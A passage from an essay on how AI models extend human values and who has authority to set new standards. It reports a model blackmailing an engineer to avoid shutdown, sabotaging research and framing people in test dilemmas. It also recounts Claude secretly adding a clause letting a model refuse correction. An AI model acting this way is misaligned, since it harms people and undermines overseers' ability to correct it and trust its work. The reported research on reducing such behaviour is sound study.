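But a concept usually allows more than one extension. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, asks in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People's existing moral practices may not contain a single correct answer, but people may still care a lot about how someone extends those practices to reach an answer. He therefore thinks teaching an AI to extend them may be less like teaching it mathematics and more like raising it in a culture.

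The record of past revisions is also biased, because the people whose standard won usually wrote the history, which makes the new standard look more obvious than it was. A model trained on that history could suggest many possible revisions but be poor at telling which would help people adapt, as the chickadee vision helped the Crow in Jonathan Lear's account, and which were wishful, as he considers the Ghost Dance to have been. Recombining existing ideas always raises this problem of selection, but here no experiment can settle the matter quickly.

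### How far trained values carry over

Before a model can revise a standard sensibly, it has to apply existing ones in unfamiliar settings. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how training affects this ability. Anthropic had earlier found that models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model acting as an email agent would blackmail the engineer who was about to shut it down by threatening to reveal his affair.

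They think the cause was a gap in training. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, with hardly any tool use. In the dilemmas, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from science fiction about how an AI behaves in such a story. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model still borrowed its sense of relevance where the safety training ran out, but from an older and worse precedent.

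The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI turns down similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with replies that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
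| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice looked much less like the test than the other material, because a user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk. It worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar temptations. The quality of the reasoning was crucial. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate was 19%.

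Training directly on similar dilemmas also did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of such an audit. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This gives some support to the idea that borrowed values can apply to cases people haven't covered, provided that a model learns reasons as well as verdicts. Respect for other people's choices, for example, may be relevant to a copyright dispute as well as to blackmail, even though a verdict about blackmail alone is not.

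OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs, between its general training on text and its final training, made it behave worse in situations like those in the documents. This effect tended to disappear after the model had been trained to reason. On more realistic tests with conversations and agents, a model trained on documents about good AIs scored about the same as one trained on documents about bad ones. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements lasted through later training. The two groups used different models, documents and tests, so it's unclear which result is typical.

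In December, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This sober assessment comes from a team at Anthropic, which also published the most hopeful experiment.

Even the hopeful experiment tested new cases against a standard that people had already written down. The researchers could count failures because nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail an engineer. When the standard itself is in question, nobody has an answer key, and a model that stuck faithfully to the constitution might be repeating the mistake of a chemist who kept demanding an explanation of why metals look alike.

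### Proposing a standard and setting one

Even if a model found a better way to weigh clean water against the life of a ship's hull, its proposal would not by itself be the standard. Shipowners, regulators and the people who live around the harbour would have a say, and they could reject a good proposal. Similarly, a doctor may know best which treatment suits a patient and still need the patient's consent.

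OpenAI's rules for its models depend on this difference. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduces the October 2026 version, calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that limits this judgment. A model that only follows the literal instructions fails in cases its users did not foresee. But a model also goes wrong if it decides for itself what a person truly wants or which future people ought to choose, because its judgment then replaces theirs. It may warn a user that she could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its forecast of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

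The rule would apply even to a model whose forecasts were always right, so it concerns authority rather than competence. It also means OpenAI doesn't intend its models to settle a new standard of importance by themselves, however good they become at finding one. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes.

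In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to help write training documents that would make a model's acceptance of human correction seem natural even in extreme cases. Claude added a clause that let a model refuse to carry out a change it found abhorrent. Lundqvist had not asked for the clause and discovered it only after the experiment had failed. Some people would defend the clause, and Claude could have suggested it openly. By adding it without telling him, Claude came close to setting a standard for another model. This is one user's anecdote, and it doesn't show how often such things happen.

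Leaving the decision to people is hard when an AI can predict how they will respond. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can tell that one wording of a question will get a yes and another will get a no, so its choice of wording partly makes the decision. Carlsmith's main example is manipulation, where people's present idea of what counts as manipulation is too undeveloped to guide an AI that can predict their reactions far better than any advertiser. People's approval afterwards is also weak evidence that a new standard is right, because living under the standard may have changed them. In Paul's example, people who become vampires are all pleased with their choice, but their approval may be a result of the change.

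It is also unclear which people should decide. Carlsmith notes that "whose version of philosophy?" is as open a question as whose goals an AI should serve. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "help shape", but it still writes the rules. The US government had the power to tell the Crow to become farmers, but that did not make farming their measure of a good life. Lear credits Plenty Coups and the elders who interpreted his dream with what came next.

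Having a stake in a decision may matter more to who has the right to make it than to who can make it well. The people who will drink the water and sail in the ships have a claim to decide how to weigh one against the other, and a model that will do neither does not, even if its proposal is the best one. But a stake alone doesn't qualify anyone to decide. An infant has a great deal at stake in her medical care but no say in it, and a judge has to step aside from a case in which she stands to gain.
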